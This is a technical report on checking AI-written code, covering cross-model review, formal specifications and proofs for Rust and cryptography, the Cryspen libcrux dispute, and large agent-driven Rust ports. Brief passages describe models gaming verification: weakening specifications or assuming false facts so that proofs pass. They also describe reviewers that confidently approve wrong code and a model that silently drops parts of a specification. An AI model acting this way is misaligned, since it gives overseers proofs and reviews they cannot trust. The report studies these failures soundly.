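*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examines whether different models notice different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so these results do not establish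 that mixing models helps.

On code alone, Claude scored best, with an F1 of 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same prompt and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. Across all the material, Claude reviewed work about as well in the conversation that produced it as in a fresh session. A second round of review in the same conversation did worse.

These results are a weak test of the objection because Claude planted the errors. A model's blind spots are the mistakes it makes without noticing, and planted errors may not be among them. Song also scored the reviews with an automatic matcher that nobody checked by hand, and could not compare Claude's reviews with their raw output. Xiang and colleagues used real mistakes, but in short, self-contained programs, where a reviewer does not have to discover an unwritten rule in a C library.

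Choosing another company's model also doesn't guarantee independent errors. Song cites Kim et al., who analyzed more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

The git2 audits give an example closer to unsafe code. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek come from different companies, but without guidance neither found any incomplete safety contract that was not already public, so using both would not have helped. Telling either model to examine the contracts helped a little.

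## What does a formal proof settle, and what does it leave to trust?

A formal proof can show that code is free of a certain kind of error on every input, which no reviewer can do. But it covers only the properties stated in the specification, and it relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and any surrounding code that has no proof. Models can now write many specifications themselves, and in one study of unsafe Rust this cost less than a dollar per function. However, about a third of the specifications that passed the checker in that study were incomplete or meaningless.

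### What a verifier checks

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition P states which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition Q states which outputs are correct for each of them. If C(x) is the program's output on input x, the verifier tries to prove

∀x : P(x) ⇒ Q(x, C(x))

A formal proof shows that every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. A test checks this for only one input at a time.

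*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker et al., 2026) shows how a proof can succeed and still be worthless. Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A verifier can prove that a correct sorting program meets this specification, but it can also prove the same of a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification's author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The verifier can't detect this omission because it has only the code and the specification, not the original request.

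A faulty precondition can do as much damage. If no input meets P, the formula is true of every program, so the verifier accepts any code. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote a specification with such a precondition, which accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. The postcondition still accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every incorrect one.

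Even when the specification is right, users have to trust the verifier, the compiler, the processor and any unproved code that the program calls. In cryptography, a proof about outputs also doesn't rule out timing leaks or establish the hardness assumptions that security depends on.

### Contracts for unsafe Rust

Kani, the bounded model checker introduced earlier, is often the most practical tool for unsafe Rust. It looks for errors such as reading freed memory or going past the end of an array, without anyone having to specify them. But someone does have to write an unsafe function's safety contract in a form Kani can read, because the function is allowed to misbehave if its caller breaks the contract. Once Kani has verified a function, it can use the contract in place of the function's code when checking callers, which makes larger programs manageable.

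Writing these contracts is slow expert work. Wang and colleagues built KaPilot, published in July 2026, to have models do it:

1. One agent turns the function's documentation into a list of safety requirements, following references to related functions.
2. A second agent writes the contract from that list. It does not see the body of the function, because models that see the code tend to describe what it does, including its mistakes.
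3. A third agent compares the contract with the list and sends it back if a requirement is missing or too strict.
4. Kani checks the function against the contract. If this fails, the second agent gets the counterexample and tries again.
5. If it succeeds, the system adds a postcondition that can never be true and runs Kani again. If Kani still accepts the function, the contract is vacuous, like the one that Nair and colleagues wrote.

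The researchers tested the system on 54 functions from Rust's standard library that already had contracts written by experts. They rated a contract as good if Kani accepted it, its precondition was no stricter than the experts', and its postcondition was at least as strong.

| Model | Good | Passed Kani but incomplete or vacuous | Did not pass | Average cost per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 16 | 4 | $0.26 |
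| GPT-5 | 31 | 17 | 6 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28 | 15 | 11 | $0.02 |

The paper's headline success rate of 88.9% is the share of GPT-5's contracts that passed Kani, but only 57.4% of the contracts were good. One of the weak contracts was for a function that returns a copy of a pointer with a new address. The experts' contract requires the result to have the requested address, while KaPilot's requires only that the result not be null.

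Two researchers needed over 30 hours to tell good contracts from bad, even with experts' contracts to compare against, which most projects don't have. On 70 functions from popular Rust libraries, 71.4% of GPT-5's contracts passed the Kani verifier, but nobody knows how many of those are complete.

The functions are also small, averaging 10 lines in the standard library set and 16 in the other. The researchers had to leave out 27 of 97 library functions that Kani couldn't handle, for instance because they contained assembly language or asynchronous code. Kani's contracts also can't directly express that memory must stay unchanged while a reference to it is in use. The errors in the ssh2 wrapper and Bun's PathString were about how long memory stays valid. The models in the study are from 2025, so newer ones would probably write better contracts, but they would face the same limits in Kani.

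Mistakes in memory-safety contracts are easier to expose than the mistake in the sorting example. If a precondition is too weak, Kani finds an input that makes the function misbehave. If the precondition is too strict, or the postcondition guarantees too little, the proof of some caller should fail. This works because the final requirement, no undefined behavior, is the same for every program, so nobody has to guess it. But the project must also verify the callers, which a public library's maintainers cannot do. The method also doesn't help with rules specific to one kind of program, such as never reusing a nonce.

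Other tools, such as Verus, prove properties without a bound. In Verus, a verifier for Rust, the programmer writes the specification and enough of the proof for a solver to finish it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes VeriStruct, an AI system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 Verus modules, including linked lists, hash maps and B-trees, but does not give its cost. Data structures like these are a good target for proof because many programs use them and their intended behavior is well known.

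### Thirteen flaws in verified libraries

Cryptographers have used formal proof in deployed software for years. In February 2026, a dispute began over what they have told users about it. The Paris company Cryspen develops libcrux, a Rust library of cryptographic algorithms, and hpke-rs, which implements a standard for encrypting messages to a recipient's public key. Parts of libcrux have machine-checked proofs, and Cryspen advertised the library as offering "the highest level of assurance".

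*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification failed to catch in the two libraries. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Both sides have something to gain. Cryspen sells high-assurance software and services. Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026.

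The clearest flaw outside the verification boundary is in how hpke-rs numbers its messages. Each message needs a new nonce, which the library derives from a counter, and the standard requires a program to stop before the counter passes 2⁹⁶ − 1. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), hpke-rs kept the counter in a 32-bit number and compared it with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach, so the check never triggered. A Rust debug build stops when a number overflows, but in a release build the counter went back to zero after 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, and the library began to reuse nonces. A program would reach that point in about 50 days if it sent 1,000 messages a second under one key, which few programs do. The repair was a single line. A proof could have caught the error, but nobody had attempted one for this code.

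Inside the boundary, the simplest flaw is a wrong constant in the specification of the encryption standard ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. The standard defines the expansion of a number y as

⌊(3329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹ but added 1664, which is the right constant for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3329. The specification's author had apparently used 1664 for both. With d = 4, the specification turned 0 into 104 and 1 into 312, when the correct results are 0 and 208.

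Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen CE Labs, acknowledges that the Rust code had the right formula. This flaw therefore gave no user a wrong result. It survived for a year and a half because Cryspen's build "admitted" the module that should have linked the code to the specification, which means it accepted the module's proofs without checking them. The project's status page still listed the module as verified.

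The code did not match the wrong definition in the specification, so an honest attempt to finish the proofs would have failed and exposed the mistake. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code was correct by that definition. It is more worrying when the code and the specification contain the same mistake, because then the proof succeeds. That could easily happen if one model misreads a standard and then writes both.

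### Cryspen's reply and the record of HACL*

Cryspen answered a week after the first findings with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by its chief research scientist (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan acknowledges two of the bugs. One was in code he had written to substitute for a processor instruction, and that code never ran on the machines he tested. The other was in an unverified wrapper around verified code. He does not mention hpke-rs. He writes that Cryspen documents which modules it has verified, and that it had begun revising its website to describe this more precisely.

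He also writes that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. In response, Symbolic Software looked for bugs and found the wrong constant and two other errors. One of those two was a supposedly proven statement that certain 12-bit numbers all fit in a single bit.

Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen merges it. This is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's finding that the build skipped the proofs of slow modules by default and that no automated job in the repository ever turned them on. The false statement about 12-bit numbers was in one of those modules.

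Bhargavan's best evidence is the record of HACL*, an older library he helped develop, which Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines in F*, a language designed for proof, and compiled them into about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C have no proof. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C, for example in code that handles byte order on processors the team had not tested.

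If proof made no difference, the verified 99% of the generated code should have contained nearly all the bugs, but Bhargavan reports that it didn't. This is his own account, without a full list of bugs, and it doesn't cover the timing leaks that compilers can add to code like this. It is still good evidence that proof removes most ordinary errors from the code it covers, and it suggests that reviewers of partly verified code should check the unverified parts first.

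Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library. He reports that the two projects differ considerably in how they document the boundary and in whether they run their proofs automatically.

The parties also disagree about each other's behavior. Symbolic Software writes that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later merged them under another name. Cryspen's advisory, listed by GCVE as *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the fixed issues. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* felt that Kobeissi had not acted proportionately or in good faith. Whether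 the flaws were real doesn't depend on this dispute, and anybody can check the most important ones in the public code.

### Proofs about a translation

Kobeissi later examined Cryspen's tools in *Verification Facade* (2026). F* cannot read Rust, so Cryspen uses a program called hax to translate Rust code into F*, and the proofs are about the translation. Kobeissi argues that the translation can differ from the program users run, and he wrote five small cryptographic programs to demonstrate this. All five compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning, yet each has a security gap that the proof does not reveal.

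One of them again concerns overflow. Hax translates Rust's + as an addition that must never overflow, which matches a debug build. F* then proves that the result is correct if the function's precondition holds. In a release build, a caller that breaks the precondition gets a wrong number and no error. Verifying every caller would close the gap, but unverified callers are common, as the hpke-rs counter shows.

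Another of Kobeissi's programs exploits a command that makes F* assume a statement without proof. The signature scheme Ed25519 requires a program to clear a particular bit of the secret key. This program sets the bit instead, and its next line uses the command to assume that the bit is clear. That assumption contradicts what F* can derive from the code, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that F* accepted every remaining claim about the function.

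These are demonstrations, not bugs he found in libcrux. Few honest programmers would write the second one, but an agent trying to get a proof to pass might. Amster and colleagues describe a similar risk with AlphaVerus, whose developers added a step that looks for trivial programs that satisfy a specification. Without that step, a model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken the specification. Reviewers can at least search a proof for assumptions, which is much easier than searching code for a missing invariant.

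Kobeissi also grants that hax works as claimed for simple functions with precise specifications and loops of fixed length. Much cryptographic code fits this description, but loops that draw random numbers until one is suitable have no fixed length.

### How often models write the wrong specification

Cryspen's experts got ML-KEM's specification wrong even though they had a public standard to copy from. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often make such mistakes when they work from an informal request. The researchers gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked them to write a Verus specification for each one, but not the program. Each agent had Verus, its documentation, a worked example, and up to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

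The researchers graded the answers without expert specifications by turning each answer's specification into a program that accepts or rejects examples. A good specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. For example, if the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, a specification that accepts any position of that number is too weak. Contestants had devised many of the examples to break each other's programs, so these tend to test cases a programmer would forget.

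| Model | Specification correct on all examples | Correct on the valid examples alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the columns is the share of specifications that accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't, as in the sorting example. That share was nearly one in five for GPT-5.3 Codex. The open models at the bottom mostly failed earlier, because many of their specifications did not compile.

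GPT-5.3 Codex often wrote a faulty specification for a problem it could solve. The researchers had also tested its Python code for 187 of the problems whose specification it got wrong, and it had solved 153 of them. For those 153, asking the model for a specification and a proof would have added a faulty specification to code that already passed its tests.

These models date from early 2026, and training for this task helps a great deal. In November, *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reported training an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to write specifications in the proof language Lean. With four attempts per problem, the model produced an acceptable specification for 14.3% of the test problems before training and 84.3% after, more than any of the leading closed models tested. Test cases and judge models decided which specifications were acceptable. The same kind of tests and judges had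 also approved the specifications and programs that other models wrote for the 300 test problems. Experts still found errors in 21 of those problems, and attempts to prove the programs correct revealed one more. The error rate was therefore about 7%, on short puzzles with clear descriptions.

People write faulty specifications too. One of the 350 existing Lean tasks that Nair and colleagues brought together asks for the area of a triangle given its base and height. The reference specification, against which the benchmark grades models, puts the rule for a nonzero base inside a clause that applies only when the base is zero, so it accepts 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3. Amster and colleagues cite another benchmark whose developers read their own specifications and judged about a tenth of them too weak and a further sixth badly translated from the task.

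Nair and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for all 350 tasks in four setups. Between 69% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed, depending on the setup and the source of the tasks. It is unclear how many of these were correct, because the tests covered only 189 of the tasks, and 357 of the 469 results recorded as not passing were errors in the testing software. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they didn't measure how often models write preconditions that exclude inputs they should accept.

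### Checking a specification against the request

The obvious way to check for a wrong specification, asking a model whether it matches the request, misses some errors. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex check 191 of its own faulty specifications this way, and it approved 49 (26%).

Amster and colleagues suspect that reading the request biases a model's judgment of the specification. They think a model that has read a request for a sorting program tends to see sorting in the specification, whether or not it is there. Their tool, claimcheck, released in October 2026, splits the work between two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request. The second compares this translation with the request without seeing the specification. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the translation described a result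 with all elements except the last, which gave the second model a mismatch to report.

The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each containing a request and a formal statement. Many such benchmarks create faulty pairs by editing correct ones, so a judge can score well by noticing signs of editing. To prevent this, the researchers also rewrote about a thousand correct statements without changing their meaning. They scored the judge by averaging the share of correct pairs it accepted and the share of faulty pairs it rejected.

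| Language | One model, both texts | The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |

Most of the improvement over the middle column comes from fewer false alarms. Claimcheck caught slightly more of the faulty pairs than the single model in Dafny (94.5% versus 92.3%) but fewer in Lean (88.4% versus 95.9%). Missing a fault can lead to a proof of the wrong thing, which is worse than taking up some of a reviewer's time with a false alarm, so for unverifiable code the single model might be the better choice in Lean.

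Only the 362 Dafny pairs concern programs. The rest are statements of math contest problems, and in Isabelle and Rocq the great majority of the faults reverse the statement's meaning, which is easy to notice. All 182 faulty Dafny contracts had passed Dafny's verifier, so only claimcheck or a similar tool could have caught them automatically.

The two-step method may not remain useful, for two reasons. First, stronger judges gain little from it. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 92% and 96% as a single model with the list, and a version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the specification changed this by less than a point. Second, in an earlier comparison from a project called Mathesis, which used mistakes models had made instead of planted ones, back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.85 for a single judge. That test used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, so it doesn't settle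 the matter either.

### Are specifications the only check that scales?

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, makes the strongest case for relying on specifications. He argues that human review can't keep up with agents, but a machine can check any amount of code against a specification, and models can help write the specifications. He concludes that specifications are the "only scalable mechanism" left for finding out whether code does what its user wanted.

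Whether Lahiri is right that there has to be a specification depends on what counts as one. Lahiri includes ordinary tests, which makes the claim easier to defend but much weaker, since a passing test establishes little about a data race or an unsafe block. If a specification has to be a contract that a verifier can prove, the claim is too strong, because Momeu and Sen's agents cheaply found hundreds of defects in Rust libraries without anybody writing a specification first. Those audits scale as well as anything else discussed here, but they can't show that no defects remain, and Lahiri is right that showing this requires a specification.

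He also accepts that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. This limits how far the approach scales, because somebody has to read the specifications, and they can be longer than the code. In the KaPilot study, GPT-5's contracts averaged 18 lines for standard library functions that averaged 10. A reviewer might still prefer the contract, since it lists conditions that the code leaves unstated. To reduce the reading, Lahiri proposes specifying larger units, since one well-chosen invariant for a whole data structure can replace hundreds of contracts for individual functions.

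Another answer is to ask the user about examples instead of logic, because people are good at judging examples. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs for a request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a small study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

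It is much less suited to the code that worries reviewers most. Two versions of a wrapper around a C library can return the same text for every input even though one frees the memory too early. Two encryption programs can each decrypt their own messages even though one reuses nonces. In both cases, the user would see no disagreement to resolve. Lahiri lists concurrency and shared state among the unsolved problems in specification research, and notes that most results so far are for self-contained functions.

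The approach has gone furthest where a compiler can generate the code from the specification. 3DGen, another system from Lahiri's group, has agents read the standard for a network protocol and describe its message format in a small dedicated language. A compiler then turns the description into a parser in C or Rust, with a proof that the parser is memory-safe and matches the description. It has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including those of DNS and QUIC. Reviewers don't need to check the pointer arithmetic, but they still have to compare each description with the published standard.

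## Which combinations of proof, testing and review have been tried at scale?

The largest published projects combine an existing test suite with human review of part of the code and, often, AI review. GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime to Rust is one of the two largest. Agents wrote most of its 800,000 lines, and nobody read all of them. Two papers from 2026 recommend starting from a written specification instead, but their tests covered programs of at most a few hundred lines. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared different combinations under controlled conditions.

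### The GitHub Copilot runtime

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes using Copilot to help move the Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime is the program behind GitHub's coding agent. It manages sessions, calls models and executes their tool calls, and products such as VS Code depend on it. The post is also an advertisement, since GitHub sells Copilot.

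*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in model usage. Toub thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the bindings that let other programs use the runtime.

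Unlike Bun's team, which switched to Rust in a single merge, GitHub replaced the runtime piece by piece. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) outline the process:

1. Agents translated one part of the runtime, each working on its own branch. For the code that coordinates sessions, Toub's main session started 15 others.
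2. The new Rust code took over from the TypeScript inside the working program. The two languages communicated through N-API, the interface that lets Node.js load compiled code.
3. The existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, ran against the mixture.
4. Engineers reviewed the changes and helped with builds and the connections between the two languages, while GitHub kept shipping releases.

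This gave users a chance to find problems in one part before the next arrived, but the steps were still large. The port consisted of 128 pull requests, which averaged about 6,250 lines if they contained all the new Rust. That is roughly a hundred times the median at the company that doubled its output. Jovanović writes that no human read all 800,000 lines. Even at 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one person would need 40 working weeks to read them once.

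A port from TypeScript to Rust should need much less unsafe code than Bun's port from Zig, because TypeScript has no raw pointers to carry over. Unsafe code is most likely to appear at the boundary with Node.js, since N-API is a C interface and the Rust compiler can't check the code on the other side.

Concurrency may be a bigger concern. Node.js normally runs a program's JavaScript on one thread, so the original code had little need for locks. If the Rust version spreads the same work over several threads, it could deadlock, or two threads could act on the same outdated check. The compiler would catch neither problem, and nobody writing tests for the TypeScript version had a reason to check for them.

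GitHub also offers a faster mode in which another program loads the runtime into its own process. This mode was still optional as of early October. It makes any unsafe code more dangerous, because a memory error could also corrupt the host program's data.

### Comparing outputs, or moving in small steps

Smaller projects have used stricter checks. Andreas Kling, who founded the web browser Ladybird, ported part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). This part turns a program's text into bytecode, the instructions that the engine executes. Kling directed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through hundreds of small prompts, and several models, told to look for faults, then reviewed the result. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks.

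Kling required the old and new versions to produce identical output, byte for byte, and he reports no regressions. This check is more demanding than an ordinary test suite because it can reveal differences that no test author thought of. It is well suited to catching the kind of mistake behind most of Bun's regressions, where the Zig and Rust looked alike but behaved differently. However, it works best for code that takes text and returns data, and it can miss memory errors, because code that reads freed memory can still return the right bytes.

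*A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes using Claude on a harder target. OCaml's runtime includes a garbage collector, so much of its code consists of memory operations that safe Rust forbids. The developer steered Claude through the C code line by line and ran OCaml's test suite unchanged. The new runtime can also run the OCaml compiler while it builds itself, which is a good stress test because a compiler allocates and discards many objects. But a line-by-line copy of a garbage collector presumably keeps most of the original's raw pointers, so the move to Rust adds few guarantees by itself.

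Danjou, whose company Mergify makes tools for managing pull requests, took smaller steps. His team moved a command-line program from Python to Rust one command at a time, and a thin layer of code sent each request to the Rust version if one existed and otherwise to the Python version. Danjou says he can't write Rust, so he could judge each command's behavior much better than its code. That may be acceptable for a small tool, but it would be a poor basis for approving an unsafe block. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft also moved a running service from Python to Rust.

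Some teams use agents for individual changes to existing low-level code. Microsoft tried this for ten months in the repository that holds the .NET runtime, including its garbage collector and just-in-time compiler. Copilot's agent opened 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535 of them while keeping full responsibility for what it shipped. The agent opened about 20 pull requests a week, which a large team can plausibly review. In July, Bun's backlog of open agent pull requests was growing by more than 20 a day.

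OpenAI, which sells Codex, describes having agents test their own work by operating the finished application. The agents can click through its interface, search its logs and check whether it starts in under 800 milliseconds. These checks are useful because they don't depend on the agent's own assessment of its code, but they can't reveal a broken invariant that hasn't yet caused a symptom.

### Leaving less unsafe code to review

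A team can also try to avoid unsafe code altogether. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) use a system called Reboot to translate six real interpreters. Interpreters often run programs from untrusted sources, so attackers can exploit memory errors in them. In safe Rust, the compiler checks the memory rules everywhere, leaving reviewers to check whether the translation behaves like the original.

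A translator that produces only safe Rust has to reorganize how the program stores and shares data, because Rust's ownership rules forbid much of what C programmers do. The result is easier to check for memory errors but harder to compare with the original. Sumner had asked for nearly the opposite, a faithful copy that was easy to compare with the Zig code but kept its pointer operations.

Some programs need unsafe code, but their developers can confine it to a small part, which makes careful review practical. The cryptographic library HACL*, which people wrote before coding agents existed, has a similar division, so reviewers can concentrate on the small part that has no proof. Rust's standard library keeps its unsafe code behind safe functions, and experts have reviewed it for years. Reviewers can still miss problems, and Bae and an AI system found ways for safe code to cause undefined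 behavior through the library.

### Does an AI reviewer need an independent reference?

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) objects to the usual practice of having one model write code and another review it. If the first model gets a rule wrong, the code will be wrong too, and a reviewer that sees only the code has nothing to compare it with. Using a model from another company makes shared mistakes less likely, but that model still has no statement of what the code was meant to do. Zietsman concludes that review needs both different models and an outside reference, and that most companies provide neither.

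Zietsman recommends a reference made up of examples in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then expect this result", which a tool can run as tests. Zietsman compared such tests with AI review in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. Each model reviewed each function five times without seeing the tests.

The first set had textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found every one in every run. The bugs in the second set each broke a convention of some profession. Claude found three of those in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never noticed that a function interpolated interest rates linearly, where bond traders use logarithms.

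For the third set, Zietsman chose more obscure conventions and added other models. The table shows how many times each model found the bug in five runs.

| What the function got wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the day starts in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
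| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The cost on an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The tests caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman acknowledges that they were almost certain to, since their author knew where each bug was. The experiments are more useful for showing how reviewers behave when they don't know a rule. The fuel function had swapped the 30-minute and 45-minute reserves, and in all five runs Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and declared the code correct.

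Two accidents in Zietsman's experiments suggest that a written rule, or even a stray clue, can make a large difference to what a reviewer finds. In a first attempt at the second experiment, the comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the comments to test what Claude knew by itself. In the third experiment, Amazon Q found the gas-trading bug in all five runs when the code contained an unused import that hinted at the answer, but in only two after Zietsman deleted the import.

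Zietsman therefore proposes this order:

1. People approve written examples of what the code must do. Models can help draft them.
2. An automatic process runs these examples and other tests, and rejects any code that fails.
3. An AI reviewer looks for problems of structure that nobody has turned into a rule, such as a half-finished redesign, and a person decides what to do about them.

For unsafe code, this gives AI reviewers too small a role. The rules of the language provide an independent standard for memory safety, and a reviewer of a C wrapper can also read the C library, as Momeu and Sen's agents did. Examples are a weak check on soundness because each tests only one use of a function.

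Zietsman is also too pessimistic about concurrency, classing timing-dependent races as defects that nobody can specify before the program runs and leaving them to monitoring after release. Race detectors and model checkers find many of these races before release. Zietsman's argument is strongest for project-specific rules, such as how a company keeps its nonces unique after restoring a backup, because no reviewing model will supply a rule that nobody has written down.

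### A proved specification and unread code

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) goes further, with a method in which no one reads the code. An engineer writes and reviews a specification, a model helps prove its main invariant, and the model then generates the program. Farchi, who works at IBM Research, tried this with ChatGPT on a simulated bank.

The specification gives each account a a balance B(a). A transfer of an amount f subtracts f from one account and adds it to another if the first has enough money, and otherwise does nothing. The invariant is that no transfer changes the total amount of money. Writing B′ for the balances after a successful transfer,

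∑ B′(a) = ∑ B(a) − f + f = ∑ B(a)

ChatGPT wrote the proof, and Farchi checked it by hand. The generated program also adds up all the balances before and after each transfer and checks that the totals match.

When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the proof hardly changed, because a scheduled transfer is just an ordinary transfer that happens later. One attraction of the method is that a single well-chosen invariant can cover a growing amount of code.

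An invariant might hold throughout a run only because the run never included a situation that could break it, so Farchi asked ChatGPT which situations a run should include. ChatGPT listed transfers that fail for lack of funds, transfers scheduled for later, and several transfers in one step. Farchi judged the list adequate, and a generated program reported that it had covered every situation on the list.

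The proof missed a serious error, though. When ChatGPT rewrote the specification in a formal notation called Z, it left out the requirement that the sender own the account the money comes from, so one customer could have spent another's money. The proof still worked because the total would have stayed the same. Farchi found the omission only by reading the specification.

The specification also does not require the two accounts to be different, although the proof assumes they are. If they are the same, the formal definition gives one account two new balances, and a program that calculated both before storing either could create money. If every account were equally likely, about one in six random transfers in Farchi's simulation would have the same source and target, yet the totals always matched. ChatGPT presumably wrote code that updates one balance after the other, or that avoids such transfers.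 Either way, the specification did not require the choice that made the program correct on this point.

Farchi acknowledges a larger gap, which is that nobody proved that the program does what the specification says. The method relies on the model for that step. The runtime checks help only in situations that occur during a run. Farchi also found that when a specification was longer than a few pages, ChatGPT sometimes dropped parts of it with no indication in its output.

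This gap matters a great deal for concurrent code. The simulation performs one transfer at a time, but in a real bank two threads could lose an update to a balance, as with the shared counter described earlier. Money would then appear or vanish even though the proof about the specification still held. A person could also read 265 lines in about an hour, so the study can't show whether leaving code unread is safe in a program too long to read.

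### What each step costs, and where work piles up

Writing the code is no longer the expensive part of a port. In the two largest ports, GitHub spent about 15 cents on model usage for each line of Rust, and Bun spent about 16 cents for each line it added. Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude Code, reports that its developers individually moved ten code packages, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long, to new languages within a month.

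| Step | Model usage | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Porting the Copilot runtime | About $120,000 | One engineer directed the agents for 14.5 weeks, and colleagues reviewed the work |
| Porting Bun | About $165,000 before the merge | One engineer watched the agents for 11 days, and the team took three more months to reach a stable release |
| Auditing a Rust library (Momeu and Sen) | $44 for the median audit | Maintainers still had to deal with 57 of the 83 reported defects |
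| Writing one safety contract (KaPilot) | $0.02 to $0.41 | Two researchers spent over 30 hours telling good contracts from bad |

These figures are for different kinds of work, so they can't show which method is the best value. But in every row, the slow step is a person deciding whether a translation, a bug report or a contract is right, and a model can produce more of these than people can judge. Zietsman cites a 2026 survey of Google engineers, which similarly found that the time they save on writing code goes into auditing it.

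Specifications shift this work from checking code to checking the specification. Zietsman also cites a study at BMW in which a model wrote test scenarios for a feature in under five minutes, often saving a developer a full day. Somebody still had to check that the scenarios described the right behavior. Checking scenarios instead of code is worthwhile if they are shorter and clearer than the code, but safety contracts don't always meet that condition.

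Waiting for checks to run can also delay the work, especially with thorough tools such as Miri or with slow proofs like the ones Cryspen's build skipped. Teams under pressure seem to respond to both kinds of delay by checking less.

### Why these accounts can't be ranked

The ports differ in their languages, models, test suites and developers, so nobody can tell how much any single check contributed. Most of the accounts come from people who did the work or sell the tools, and developers whose ports failed have less reason to write about them. Farchi's study has no control condition, and the same person wrote the specification and judged whether the program was correct.

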